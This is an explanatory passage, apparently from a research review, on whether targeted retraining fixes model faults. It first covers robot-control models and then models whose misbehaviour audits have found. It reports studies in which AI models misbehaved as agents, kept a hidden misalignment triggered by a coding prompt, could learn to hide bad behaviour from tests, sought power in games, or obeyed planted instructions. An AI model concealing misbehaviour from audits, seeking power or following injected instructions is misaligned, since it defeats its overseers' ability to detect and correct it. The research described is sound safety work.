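Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed most of this advice in *VLA-GAUGE*. They tested 12 vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, on 270 simulated tasks covering six abilities, such as spatial reasoning and combining several skills. The models succeeded 22.3% of the time on average. Xiao and colleagues then repeated the tests with disturbances such as shifted images and noisy movements.

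For retraining, they selected the scenarios in which all 12 models had failed every attempt, 27 without disturbances and 56 with them. They split these at random into training and test scenarios that shared no task or layout, which left six test scenarios without disturbances and 11 with them. They varied the training scenarios according to the diagnosis, for example by moving objects a few centimetres where spatial reasoning was weak, and recorded 50 successful demonstrations of each.

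They used the demonstrations to fine-tune π0.5, the best of the 12 models, with a separate adapter for each problem. **This is supervised training by imitation, not reinforcement learning.**

The success rate rose by 72.4 points on the test scenarios without disturbances, and the robustness score rose by 31.8 points on those with disturbances. Luck in the selection explains very little of either gain, because each model made 50 attempts per scenario, and a model with a true success rate of 6% would fail all 50 only about 5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also gave the original and retrained models new starting positions and random seeds.

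The small number of test scenarios is a bigger limit. The six scenarios covered six abilities, presumably one each. The 83-point gain in spatial reasoning would then rest on a single scenario, as would the much smaller 32.4-point gain in combining skills. Fifty attempts measure success in one scenario quite well but provide little evidence about others. Every model had also failed all the test scenarios, so the results can't show whether retraining made the model forget tasks it could previously do.

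Training on an existing dataset that had more demonstrations but only one disturbance at a time raised the robustness score by only 10.9 points. That comparison favours the targeted demonstrations because they contained the same combination of four disturbances as the test, and only the scenarios and some of the settings were new. The result shows that the repair carried over to new scenarios under familiar disturbances. In the setting without disturbances, Xiao and colleagues did not compare the targeted demonstrations with an equal number of untargeted ones, so the 72.4 points reflect both targeting and extra practice.

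### Repairing behaviour that an audit has found

AI developers face the same problem when tests show that a model behaves badly and they train it to stop. Most of this training does not use verifiable rewards, so the evidence from it applies to difficulty-aware sampling only by analogy. It is still the most direct evidence on whether a targeted repair holds in new situations.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in an evaluation where earlier models, acting as agents, had misbehaved. The model misbehaved less often on that evaluation, but its scores on separate automated audits did not improve. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Training on fictional stories about AIs that act admirably and on documents about the constitution,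 Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, did improve behaviour in quite different situations.

A repair can also leave the fault in place under particular conditions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and then fine-tuned it further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The rate of misbehaviour on the standard test fell to 0.1%. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, the model still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions.

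*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that repeated rounds of testing and safety training can overfit to the tests and may teach a model to hide bad behaviour. It proposes instead to predict failures from the training data before training starts, much as SimHack does for cheating.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a stricter test for repairs, in a project where AI agents search for training methods that fix known faults. The researchers hold back a second benchmark that concerns the same cause of failure but differs in its scenarios, subject or format. If a model seeks power in text-based games, the held-out test uses other games. If it makes up facts, the test uses a different dataset. If it obeys instructions planted in its input, the test moves from plain text to tasks where the model acts as an agent. The researchers then run an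 open-ended audit in which another model invents new situations as the conversation goes on.

A repair should be tested on failures with the same cause, because a fault can arise in several ways and a fix for one may not help with the others. A weakness labelled "geometry" or "charts" can likewise cover several different faults. If the policy misreads the units on an axis, a fair test of the repair is a new kind of chart with units that are easy to miss. A general chart benchmark mixes that mistake with many others, so its score may hardly change even if the repair works.
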